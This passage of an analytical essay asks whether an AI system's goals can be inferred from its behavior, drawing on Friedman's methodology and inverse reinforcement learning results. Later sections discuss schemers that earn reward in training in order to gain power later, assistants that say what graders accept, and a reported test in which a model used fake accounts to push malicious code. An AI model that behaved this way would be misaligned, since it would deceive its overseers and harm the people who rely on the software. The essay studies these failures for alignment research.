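The assumption that air resistance is negligible is true of the ball but false of the feather, and its truth clearly matters. Friedman's praise of false assumptions is much less paradoxical once "there is no air" is understood as "the air doesn't matter here".

That defense works less well for profit maximization. The vacuum assumption, as Mäki observes, removes a factor from the theory, whereas the profit assumption adds one. Assuming that there is no air is like assuming that no motive except profit affects what firms do. Assuming that firms seek profit is like assuming that the Earth pulls the ball, and that pull is what the formula describes. The example of the ball therefore supports ignoring minor motives, but not inventing the main one.

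Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman's "On the methodology of positive economics"*, makes a related distinction between idealization and substitution. An idealization simplifies a real cause, and scientists can correct it step by step, for instance by adding air friction to the formula for falling bodies. A substitution replaces the real cause with a different one that has about the same effect. For example, the assumption that leaves seek sunlight can't be corrected step by step into an account of how leaves grow. Physicists also use substitutions. They have modeled the atomic nucleus, which consists of separate particles, as a drop of liquid. The designers of the first atomic bombs relied on this model, and the fact that the bombs worked did not show that nuclei are liquid.

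The description "prefers truthful answers" could predict an assistant's behavior with 99% accuracy whether it is an idealization or a substitution. If the assistant cares mostly about truth and slightly about brevity, the description is an idealization, and adding the second motive will improve it. It is a substitution if the assistant only wants its graders' approval, because it names a different motive from the real one.

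### Looking under the hood

In 1992, the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that Friedman's conclusion doesn't follow even if prediction is all that matters. In Hausman's analogy, as Picchio recounts it, someone buying a used car wants it to drive safely, economically and comfortably, and a road test checks exactly that. The buyer would still be foolish not to look under the hood, because the parts may show how the car will perform in conditions that the test didn't include.

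A defender of Friedman can reply that the inspection is useful only because it helps predict how the car will drive. Hausman could agree, since he objects to the ban on other evidence, not to the goal of prediction. Friedman himself also relaxes the ban in a later part of the essay, where he allows that assumptions can provide indirect evidence, for example when the same assumption has worked in other hypotheses. Picchio notes that the first draft lacked this part, and that a historian attributes the addition to criticism from two colleagues.

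Picchio uses Friedman's own work as an example of why it helps to examine the assumptions underlying a prediction. In the 1950s and 1960s, low unemployment tended to go with high inflation, a relationship called the Phillips curve. Many economists thought governments could use it to lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In his 1968 address to the American Economic Association, Friedman argued that the drop in unemployment would not last. When a government expands the money supply, employers offer more work at wages that look attractive to people who still expect the old prices. Once workers notice that prices have risen, they demand higher wages, and unemployment returns to its former level.

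Textbooks later put the argument in a formula:

> inflation = expected inflation + *a* × (normal unemployment − actual unemployment)

Suppose normal unemployment is 5%, *a* is 1, and people expect the inflation they saw last year. Starting from stable prices, inflation of 2% lowers unemployment to 3% in the first year. In the second year people expect 2%, so unemployment returns to 5% despite the same inflation. An economist with data only from years when people expected stable prices would have found a perfect relationship between inflation and unemployment, but would have been wrong about what happens when a government tries to use it to lower unemployment. Friedman thought the actual adjustment was slower and that the initial effects would last two to five years.

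Friedman's argument depended on what workers believed, and he made it while the Phillips curve still seemed to predict well. Picchio imagines a critic using the 1953 essay against him by saying that the curve's assumption that expectations don't adjust works for the purpose at hand. Inflation and unemployment rose together in the recession of 1973–1975, so Friedman could say that predictions eventually decided the question. But he would have had to keep quiet until then, while governments followed bad advice for years. Historians dispute parts of the standard story about the Phillips curve, but Picchio's logical point does not depend on its accuracy.

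In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a general argument, now called the Lucas critique, that a forecasting model based on past data can fail when a government acts on it, because people respond to the new policy. Many economists therefore began to build their models from the decisions of individuals. But a model built this way can still be wrong about how people make decisions. Picchio has doubts about the results because these models often represent a whole economy by one person who foresees the effects of policy in detail and adapts at once.

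The same thing could happen to the developers of the question-answering assistant. Suppose they see that "tell the truth" predicts 99% of its answers, decide that careful grading is a waste of money, and hire cheaper graders who are wrong 20% of the time. If the assistant learns what the new graders accept, it will change its answers to suit them. "Say what graders accept" will still predict every answer, but the accuracy of "tell the truth" will fall to 80% because the developers relied on it.

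Friedman can reply that a hypothesis includes the range of cases it applies to, and that the old data covered neither the new policy nor the new graders. But anyone relying on a hypothesis needs to know its range before applying it to a new case, and one of Friedman's own examples suggests how difficult this is without knowing the motives. He predicts that treating cigarette makers as perfect competitors, firms that sell identical products and cannot influence the price, will give broadly correct results about how a cigarette tax affects prices. The same hypothesis would have failed under the price controls of the Second World War. With rising costs and a fixed legal price, perfect competitors would have produced fewer cigarettes, but the real firms produced many more.

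Friedman adds that this failure "would doubtless have been recognized before the event". He attributes the failure to each firm's desire to keep its market share and the prestige of its brand. This is a claim about the firms' aims, and it would have given an economist reason not to use the as-if hypothesis. Friedman could call it another as-if hypothesis, supported by how firms had behaved before. Even so, an economist who refused to consider evidence about the firms' aims would have been less likely to predict their output.

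### Did Friedman think causes were irrelevant?

Some readers doubt that Friedman held the view he is famous for. Hoover points to a thought experiment that Friedman and Anna Schwartz published in 1963. They imagine that the production of dressmakers' pins has risen and fallen with the business cycle for ninety years, reaching its peaks and troughs well before the economy does. They say they would still reject a pin theory of the cycle, because pins are a trifling part of the economy, nobody can conceive of a way for them to have such large effects, and no serious student of the subject has ever proposed the theory. They contrast pins with money, which is everywhere in the economy and has conceivable ways of influencing it.

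Hoover concludes that Friedman was a "causal realist", an economist looking for the true mechanisms behind what he observed. Friedman and Schwartz's 814-page history of American money uses the words "cause" and "causal" only about nine times, but Hoover finds plenty of synonyms, such as "produces" and "influences". This causal language is good evidence of how Friedman worked, but weaker evidence of what he meant in 1953, since people don't always follow their own advice on method.

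Mäki bases a realist reading partly on Friedman's statement in the essay that science looks for a simple structure beneath deceptive appearances. He also separates two uses of "as if". An economist may say that prices move as if only the most important real forces were at work, which is a claim about real forces, or that prices move as if certain forces were real, which treats those forces as fictions. Friedman's general statements fit the first use, but his example of the leaves fits the second, and Mäki openly sets that example aside as part of "rewriting" the essay.

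Other readers disagree. In 1979 the economist Lawrence Boland defended the essay as a coherent form of instrumentalism, the view that theories are only tools for prediction, and said all the essay's critics were wrong. Hoyningen-Huene thinks the dispute is misguided, because scientists with either philosophy use fictions when convenient.

This dispute matters less for goal descriptions, because successful prediction doesn't establish the agent's motive on either reading of Friedman. If he was an instrumentalist, a successful as-if hypothesis isn't a claim about the agent's motive. If he was a realist, the motive is a real question, and answering it takes other kinds of evidence, like the evidence that ruled out the pins. Economists who think a preference is just a pattern of choice would reject the question, but Friedman's argument doesn't depend on their view.

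### What a developer can take from the essay

Friedman gives two standards for deciding whether a hypothesis works well enough. The first is the accuracy of an equally acceptable alternative. The second applies when a better theory takes more work to use, in which case the gain in accuracy has to justify the extra work. Both apply to the researcher's description, "prefers truthful answers". She needs to compare the predictor's score with the description to its score without it. If a more accurate description requires her to find out what the graders would say about every question, she may reasonably keep using the current one for everyday purposes.

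A researcher who uses such a description to predict a model's behavior should state her purpose, the kinds of questions she has tested and the prediction error she measured. Within those limits, she can use the description without settling whether the model has the preference it assumes. For example, such a description may be all a company needs to estimate how often its chatbot will give the wrong opening time for a museum.

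The essay doesn't justify her concluding that the model wants to tell the truth, because she would be inferring a motive from predictions that were supposed to work without one. It also doesn't justify trusting the description when the model checks a program whose flaws its graders can't see. That would be like using the formula for a falling ball to predict the fall of a feather.

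## How many objectives fit the same behavior?

Friedman remarked that if one hypothesis fits the evidence, infinitely many do. Computer scientists have worked out in some detail which goals fit the same behavior and how those goals differ. Most of this work belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior. Here, a *reward function* describes what the agent itself wants, not a score that somebody gives it in training, although the mathematics is the same.

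In the standard setting, the agent is always in one of a finite number of states. In state *s* it takes an action *a* and moves to a state *s′*, perhaps partly by chance, and the reward function assigns that step a number, *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*). The agent's goal is a high total reward, with later rewards counting less. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy does better from any state.

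*Underdetermination* means that the evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses. More evidence may resolve it. An objective is *identifiable* if ideal data of a given kind would single it out, exactly or up to stated differences. The results below assume ideal data, usually the agent's whole policy, which no auditor of a real system has.

Even so, the observer can't recover the reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Stuart Russell with noticing in 1998 that the problem has no unique answer even with perfect information about optimal behavior. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and found it large. It includes the reward function that gives zero for everything, since every policy is optimal under it. They proposed choosing among the candidates by a rule of thumb,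 roughly that the observed policy should beat the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This rules out the zero reward, but the observer chooses the rule rather than learning it from the agent.

### Being in a place and arriving there

Some of the rivals are much less silly than wanting nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, were looking for ways to add hints to a reward function, so that a program would learn faster, without changing what it should end up doing. Their answer, *potential shaping*, gives each state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), its potential, and changes the reward to:

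> *R′*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Suppose an agent moves between two places, A and B, and can also stay where it is. The discount factor is 0.9, and *R* gives a reward of 1 for each step that ends in B. Let Φ(A) be 0. The table shows the original reward and the transformed reward when Φ(B) is 10 or 20.

| Step | Original reward *R* | Φ(B) = 10 | Φ(B) = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
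| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from A to B | 1 | 10 | 19 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | −10 | −20 |

The first agent is rewarded for being in B. The second is rewarded for arriving in B and penalized for leaving, but gets no reward for being there. The third is penalized for being in B, but gets an even larger reward for arriving and an even larger penalty for leaving. All three go to B and stay. People's behavior can also fit different motives, so a woman who has lived in Leeds for twenty years may love the city, or she may be tired of it but dread the effort of moving.

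The choices don't change because the extra terms add up to the same total for every plan from a given starting point. The first step adds γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀), and the second, discounted by γ, adds γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁). The two γΦ(*s*₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at every later step. This leaves only −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent starts, so the best plan is still the best.

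Under the original reward, staying in B forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while leaving, coming straight back and then staying is worth 9. With Φ(B) = 10 the two plans are worth 0 and −1, and with Φ(B) = 20 they are worth −10 and −11, so staying is still better by exactly 1.

Because the margins stay the same, the agent's mistakes don't help the observer tell the rewards apart either. A common model of an error-prone agent is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is the expected total reward if the agent takes that action and then acts optimally, and a higher β means fewer errors. Such an agent errs less often when more is at stake. In the example, if β is 1, it makes the worse choice about 27% of the time in either place, whichever of the three rewards it has. Ng and Russell's rule of thumb also fails here, because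 the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the same margin under all three rewards.

The penalty for leaving B is essential in the two-place example. Without it, an agent that got 10 for arriving in B would shuttle back and forth, so the observed behavior rules out the hypothesis that the agent only likes arriving in B. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the 1999 paper, quotes two researchers who had a similar problem when they taught a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

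Watching the three agents learn would not reliably distinguish them either, even though they get their rewards at different moments. Many learning programs keep a running estimate of how good each action is. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a program that receives the shaped reward makes the same updates as one that receives the original reward but starts with its estimates raised by the potential. Under a broad range of policies, nobody could distinguish the two by their behavior. So an observer who sees a learner head for B might attribute this to a reward for arriving, or to a reward for B combined with high initial estimates for B.

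Someone could argue that these are all one objective in different wordings, like the assistant that maximizes accepted answers and the one that minimizes rejected answers. A theorem in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives this view some support. If two reward functions differ only by potential shaping and the discount factor stays fixed, they give the same preference in every choice between possible futures from a given state, even if the environment starts to work differently.

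But suppose the agents become more patient, and the discount factor γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99. An agent that likes being in B will still go there. The third agent in the table will not, because it now gives more weight to the many disagreeable days that would follow. It would lose 80 overall by going to B and staying, and 0.8 by going there and leaving at once, so it does best to stay in A. If it starts in B, it should leave. The two agents made the same choices at 0.9 but make opposite choices at 0.99, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had the same objective.

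### Which differences are harmless

An engineer who wants a robot to go to B may not care which of the three rewards she has recovered. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this idea into a general method. They group reward functions that would produce the same data of a given kind, and separately group those that would give the same result in a given use. The ambiguity in the data is harmless for that use if any two reward functions that produce the same data also give the same result.

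The number of objectives that fit the same behavior depends on the kind of agent that produced it. An agent that never errs reveals only which actions are best. Suppose we change the original reward by adding a penalty of 50 for leaving B. An agent that never left B will behave as before, but an error-prone agent with β = 1, which left B by mistake 27% of the time, will now almost never leave. How often it makes a mistake depends on how much reward the mistake loses, so its behavior rules out many reward functions that a perfect agent's behavior would leave open.

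Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward function up to two kinds of change, assuming the observer knows β. One is potential shaping. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. If an action leads to heads or tails with equal probability, an agent that goes by average reward will treat a reward of 1 for each outcome the same as 2 for heads and 0 for tails.

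The table combines these results with those of the later paper by Skalse and Abate.

| Use of the recovered reward | From an agent that never errs | From a Boltzmann-rational agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the best policy in the same environment | Harmless | Harmless |
| Ranking all policies in the same environment | Usually not safe | Harmless |
| Finding the best policy with different dynamics or a different discount factor | Not safe | Not safe |

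The first entry also assumes that the agent uses every action that ties for best. The second row matters because training often fails to reach the best policy, so a developer may need a reward function that also ranks mediocre policies correctly. For example, shuttling between A and B is better than never leaving A under the original reward, but far worse when there is a penalty of 50 for leaving B, even though the best policy is the same in both cases.

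Skalse and Abate illustrate the third row, which is the discouraging one, with an agent on a slippery grid. When the agent tries to go right, it lands on the square to its right or on one of the two squares diagonally to the right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any step that ends farther right and −1 for any step that ends farther left. Another gives −1 for a step straight to the right and 2 for a diagonal step to the right, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. Under both functions, the average reward on the slippery grid is 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left, and 0 for trying to go up or down. If the grid isn't slippery and the agent moves exactly where it intends, it goes right under the first reward function and left under the second.

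Cases like this are not rare, even though the second reward function looks contrived. Skalse and Abate show that for every reward function there is another that produces the same behavior in the first environment but differs seriously from it in the second, even if the environments are nearly alike. This result depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome of an action. If an observer could assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, the grid example would no longer work. If she could assume that it depends only on where a step ends, she could rule out the last two columns of the two-place table, because they give different rewards for moving to B and for staying there. Either assumption may be reasonable, but she would have to get it from somewhere other than the behavior.

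Other data can narrow down the objective more than actions can. Suppose a judge compares short clips of behavior, somewhat as people do when developers collect their pairwise preferences. Under the original reward, one step of staying in B is better than one step of staying in A. The two are equally good if Φ(B) is 10, and B is worse if Φ(B) is 20. Skalse and colleagues show that enough comparisons of this kind would determine the judge's reward for every step that can happen. This works only if the judge makes mistakes that follow the Boltzmann formula, because the frequency of mistakes then depends on how much the two clips differ in reward. Comparisons by a judge who made no mistakes would reveal only how the clips rank.

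Skalse and Abate point out that an inferred reward has to match the agent's real intentions if the aim is to understand its motives, but not if the aim is to imitate it. The first two rows of the table are therefore reassuring only if the aim is imitation. From a reward function that is safe for finding the best policy in the same environment, we could still conclude that the agent likes being in B when it actually hates it.

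### When the agent may be bad at getting what it wants

So far the observer has known how the agent turns its wants into actions, either perfectly or with errors of a known kind. She doesn't know this about people, because they procrastinate, forget things and misjudge risks in systematic ways. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what she can infer if she must work out the agent's rationality as well as its reward.

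"Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" splits a policy into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*. The reward function represents what the agent wants. The planner represents how the agent turns what it wants into actions, including its biases, so it takes a reward function and returns a policy. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. The paper's first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that (*p*, *R*) is compatible with π. The proof is to choose a planner that returns π for every reward function. Without limits on the planner, behavior therefore can't rule out any reward function.

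Here are five pairs that fit the agent who goes to B and stays there.

| Planner | Reward function | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes long-run reward | 1 for each step that ends in B | It likes being in B and acts sensibly |
| Returns the same policy for any reward | 0 for everything | It wants nothing and acts by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | It wants to do exactly what it does |
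| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | It wants to do anything but what it does |
| Minimizes long-run reward | −1 for each step that ends in B | It hates being in B and always acts against its own interests |

The second, third and fourth rows are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs. They fit any policy, so they give no information about this agent in particular. The last row is worse in a way, because it does imply something about this agent, and this is the opposite of what the first row implies.

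Most people's reaction is that the first row is obviously the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity, on the usual formal definition, doesn't favor it. The definition is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. The argument has three steps:

1. Take any pair compatible with π, including the simplest one. A program that outputs the pair can also output π with a short addition, because it only has to apply the planner to the reward function. So π is at most slightly more complex than the pair.
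2. A program that outputs π can output each degenerate pair with another short addition, such as "reward 1 for whatever π does". So each degenerate pair is at most slightly more complex than π.
3. Therefore each degenerate pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

The pair with everything reversed is even easier to construct. Its reward function is the original with a minus sign in front, and its planner undoes the minus sign, so the pair is about as complex as the original. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether the agent likes B or hates it. Whether simplicity is a reason to believe a hypothesis at all is a separate question.

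Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a weak point in the argument. A program's length depends on the language, and a language could be designed to express the sensible pair in a single character. They restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like adding a minus sign are short, but there is no settled account of which languages are reasonable. Still, an observer would already need to know the right answer to pick a language because it made that answer short.

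They also think that for human beings the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, but they argue for this without proving it. In one well-known experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of these people would have to say how strong that bias is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a bias, though people from different cultures disagree about this and individuals are sometimes inconsistent. If the sensible pair is more complex, simplicity favors the degenerate pairs, and if it isn't, simplicity is neutral and still doesn't help the observer choose between them.

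A predictor turns a goal description into choices, much as a planner turns a reward function into behavior. Some oddities of the methods that recover such descriptions from choices look like mild versions of these planner-reward pairs. A predictor that scores 100% without any principles resembles the planner that works without a reward. A constitution that lists every choice resembles the reward for doing exactly what the agent does, and a predictor that takes on an "opposite persona" partly resembles the last row of the table. These methods usually keep the predictor fixed, which prevents the worst of these problems by assuming that the agent turns goals into choices the same way the predictor does.

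### Only plausible goals

A researcher who uses these methods might object that the theorem covers all possible reward functions, while she has considered only those a human might have. The language model she uses generates descriptions such as "prefers truthful answers" and "prefers concise answers". It never generates a description in which the system wants to avoid doing what it does.

She is right that this narrows the field, and her method depends on it. Armstrong and Mindermann would agree. People often agree about what others want and where they are being foolish. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and hold that people don't learn them from observation. A language model trained on what people write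 has presumably picked up many of them.

But this assumption doesn't come from the behavior. Another researcher who assumed that agents generally act against their own wishes would conclude from the same truthful answers that the agent prefers falsehood. Her description and her planner together would predict the agent's behavior just as well. Her assumption would be unreasonable, but no one could show that from the agent's choices.

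Every inference rests on some assumption, but some assumptions are better supported than others. A geologist has good grounds to assume that the laws of physics were the same a million years ago. We also have good grounds to assume that other people have humanlike goals, because their bodies, needs and upbringings are much like our own. For a language model, the evidence is mixed. It learned from human writing, which is some reason to expect humanlike goals, but later training strengthened whatever scored well, which is a reason to expect goals no person would have. Both reasons come from how the model was made. The researcher's 95% accuracy doesn't strengthen either of them, and her confidence that the model prefers truth can't reasonably exceed her confidence in the assumption that its goals are humanlike.

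The assumption can also lead to a wrong answer. If the model's real objective is one that nobody would think of, the method will return the closest one that people would think of, and that objective may still score well.

Even if the assumption is correct, many objectives still fit the same behavior. "Loves Leeds" and "hates moving house" are both plausible for a human, as are "tell the truth" and "say what graders accept". Requiring plausibility rules out the degenerate pairs, but most of the mistakes that would worry a developer involve plausible objectives.

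### Several motives, one reward

If the arguments for an assumption have to come from how a model was made, it makes sense to ask which motives training would produce. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, December 2025) addresses this question by treating training as selection among motives. A motive is "fit" to the extent that the actions it favors cause it to influence the model's behavior in *deployment*, when people use the model.

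Their example is a coding agent, whose reward is the number of test cases its program passes plus a score from a reward model. Mallen and Shlegeris pick out three kinds of motive that are as fit as possible in this simple picture:

- *Fitness-seekers* want influence in deployment for its own sake, or something that closely leads to it. The main example is a reward-seeker, which wants a high score.
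- *Schemers* want something that influence in deployment would help them get, such as as many paperclips as possible in the long run. They earn reward now in order to be around later.
- *Optimal kludges* are mixtures of narrower motives, such as passing the tests and pleasing the reward model, which together happen to produce the highest-scoring behavior.

Agents with any of the three motives can earn the maximum reward in training by taking the same actions. An agent with the goal its developers intended may score slightly lower. If a few of the test cases are wrong, an agent that cares about correct code will fail them, while an agent with any of the three motives will pass. A truthful question-answering assistant would likewise lose marks when its graders are mistaken. A high score in training is therefore weak evidence against the intended motive and no evidence about which of the other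 three the agent has.

On this account, which motive a model ends up with depends on everything other than reward, which Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors. These priors favor different motives. Simplicity may favor fitness-seekers and schemers, because one general motive takes less space in the network than many special ones. Counting favors schemers, because a vast number of different long-term goals would lead to scheming. Speed favors kludges, because a habit takes less computation than a plan. The intended motive may have an advantage of its own if the developers have made it salient to the model. Nobody knows how to weigh these priors against each other, so the simple picture gives a list of possible motives but little basis for choosing among them.

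Real training also differs from this picture, in some ways encouragingly. Models don't reach the highest possible reward, and many finish training without trying certain forms of cheating that would have raised their reward, so a less fit motive can survive. Developers also test models before release and change the training if they dislike what they see. This makes a plain reward-seeker less likely to survive if its behavior reveals its motive. It is less effective against a schemer, which has a strong reason to pass the tests, although a schemer may hurt its own chances by taking risks for its long-term goal. Mallen and Shlegeris think their model of training won't be much use if each change in training depends heavily on the ones before it.

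The three motives could lead to very different behavior once the model is in use. A schemer might try to gain power, while a kludge might carry on much as before. Developers would need experiments to learn whether they can find a situation that distinguishes the motives in advance.

Mallen and Shlegeris's definition of a motive raises a further difficulty. In their definition, a motive for *X* favors the actions that it believes will lead to *X*, and *X* can be as simple as a closing bracket after an opening one. They point out in a footnote that this definition can fit any behavior, because one can always credit the model with a separate motive, in each context, for the action it takes there. This is the same case as the third row of Armstrong and Mindermann's table. They consider the flexibility an advantage, since it lets them treat habits and long-range plans in the same terms, and they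 say that motives are only a way to model the AI's inputs and outputs. But they also introduce motives as a class of computations inside the AI, which training can strengthen or weaken, and it isn't clear that both accounts can be right. If a motive is only a summary of inputs and outputs, then two motives that would produce the same outputs in every situation are not competing hypotheses, and the implicit priors have no role in choosing between them. If a motive is a computation, "this model is a reward-seeker" is a causal claim, which could be false even if it predicts everything the model does.

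## Do tests in new situations narrow the field to one?

Motives that earn the same score in training may lead to different behavior elsewhere, so the obvious next step is to test the agent in new situations. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin gave a general reason for optimism about such tests in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991). They argued that a hypothesis makes predictions only together with background assumptions, which scientists keep revising. Scientists also keep building instruments that let people observe more. Two hypotheses that make the same predictions today may therefore make different ones later.

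For example, if the Earth moves around the sun, nearby stars should seem to shift slightly over a year. In 1600 nobody could detect such a shift, so the positions of the stars couldn't show whether the Earth moved. Friedrich Bessel measured the shift in 1838. Similarly, the invented documents that Højmark and colleagues used in training gave observers a new way to tell apart models that would have looked alike on ordinary training tasks.

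Laudan and Leplin also argued that hypotheses with the same predictions can differ in how well they are supported. They imagined a preacher who claims that reading scripture brings on puberty. He cites a study in which boys were made to read it from the age of seven, and all of them had reached puberty by sixteen. His hypothesis predicted this result, but the result doesn't support it, because the boys would have reached puberty anyway. Similarly, a predictor's success doesn't support "prefers truthful answers" if the predictor scores almost as well without it.

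Their argument shows that rival hypotheses may predict different behavior in new situations, but not that any given pair will. No new question would distinguish the assistant that works out what its graders want from the one with the complete table of answers. When a new test does produce an unexpected result, the observer still has to decide what it is evidence against.

### Blaming the goal or the beliefs

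The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one background assumption is wrong. The American logician W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics to all knowledge. Before 1838, astronomers could not detect the shift in the stars' positions that a moving Earth should produce, which seemed to count against the Earth's motion. Supporters of Copernicus blamed the assumption that the stars were close enough for the shift to be visible, and they were right. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier similarly defended Newton's theory of gravity by attributing an oddity in Mercury's orbit to unseen matter near the sun, but this time the theory itself was wrong.

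With agents, the background assumptions include what the agent believes and how competent it is. Suppose the question-answering assistant approves a program with a hidden security flaw. An observer who thinks it prefers the truth can say that it missed the flaw, while one who thinks it wants its graders' approval can say that it saw the flaw and kept quiet. Each observer can keep her hypothesis even though the test put the assistant in a new situation.

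In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) describes how an observer who knows an agent's goal can work out its beliefs. The agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one works. The experimenter varies the probability of that condition, tells the agent about each change, and notes when it switches treatments.

To see how this works, suppose drug A cures 90% of bacterial infections and no viral ones, and drug B works only on viral ones. The agent switches from B to A when the chance of a bacterial infection reaches 40%. At that point the two drugs must seem equally good to it:

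> 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.6 × *b*

Here *b* is the cure rate that the agent expects from B in viral cases. If the agent cares equally about all patients, *b* is 0.6. But an agent that expects B to cure only 30% of viral cases, and cares twice as much about those patients, would switch at the same point. The experiment gives one equation, so the observer needs to know either the goal or the belief to solve for the other. If the observer knows the goal, they can use a long series of such experiments to recover everything the agent believes about the causes that matter to that goal, provided the agent keeps choosing well. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, no series of experiments is enough to recover both the goal and the beliefs.

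Some excuses are still better than others, because the observer can often test a background assumption separately. She could check whether the assistant finds the same kind of flaw in programs where its graders would also notice it. If it nearly always does, "it missed the flaw" is a poor explanation, though still a possible one.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, faced a real case of this kind in July 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack during one of their cybersecurity tests. Such an attack slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving the code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's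 behaviour*, then recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated too, which would mean it attacked because of a false belief. However, its reasons were invalid, and it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

A false belief is a weak explanation for those attacks, but it isn't ruled out, because a model's answer to a direct question may differ from what it assumes while it works. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning.

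### What experiments can recover

If the observer can assume that the agent understands its situation and acts sensibly, experiments can rule out many possible objectives. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an experimenter who watches the same agent in several environments she chooses. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square *y* that lies on some of the shortest routes. Its behavior in the first maze fits both possibilities. But if the experimenter moves the walls so that *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, and the agent goes to *y*, she learns that *y* matters to it and roughly how much.

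Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity experimental, and prove that an experimenter with complete control over the environment can eliminate it. Their method has two stages:

1. *Find the best and worst states.* The experimenter gives the agent a free choice between two states, and repeats this as a knockout tournament. One experiment can test many pairs at once, so with 100 states she needs seven rounds to find the best state and at most seven more to find the worst.
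2. *Place the other states between them.* For each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there for good and a gamble that sends it permanently to either the worst state or the best. Suppose it is indifferent when the chance of the worst state is 30%. Then the state is worth 0.7 on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. The experimenter can halve the range of uncertainty for every state in each experiment, so seven more experiments fix all the rewards to within 0.01.

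About 20 experiments would therefore be enough for 100 states. Real experimenters have less control over the environment. In one simulation by Amin and Singh, the experimenter could only build walls on a 10-by-10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best version of a standard method had an error of more than 5. For experimenters with limited options, Amin and Singh prove that the simple strategy of always choosing the environment guaranteed to rule out the most remaining rewards works nearly as well as any other.

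No experiment can remove all the ambiguity. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes what the agent does. This ambiguity seems harmless, and Amin and Singh compare it to counting money in cents instead of dollars. Experiments also can't rule out a constant reward, which fits any behavior, so the experimenter has to assume that the agent isn't indifferent among all outcomes.

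She also has to assume that the agent acts optimally in every environment and that its reward depends only on the state. The second assumption rules out many alternative reward functions before she runs any experiments. If rewards could depend on the transition from one state to the next, she could not distinguish those that differ only by potential shaping by changing the environment, as long as the agent's discount factor stayed the same.

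Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, drop the assumption that the agent never errs, and let the reward depend on both the state and the action. Their agent's choices are random in much the same way as a Boltzmann-rational agent's, and the observer knows the number λ that sets how random they are. Cao and colleagues, who cite the Lucas critique as a reason to look for the actual reward, first show what a single policy leaves open. For any numbers *v*(*s*) that an observer cares to assign to the states, this reward fits the policy π perfectly:

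> *f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ × (average of *v* over the next state)

The value *v*(*s*) measures how good the agent's long-run prospects are from state *s*. Each choice reflects both its immediate reward and the prospects that follow, so the two can't be separated using one policy alone. A second discount factor γ changes how much the prospects count but not the immediate reward. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies for the same reward, under two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments, usually determine the reward up to an added constant.

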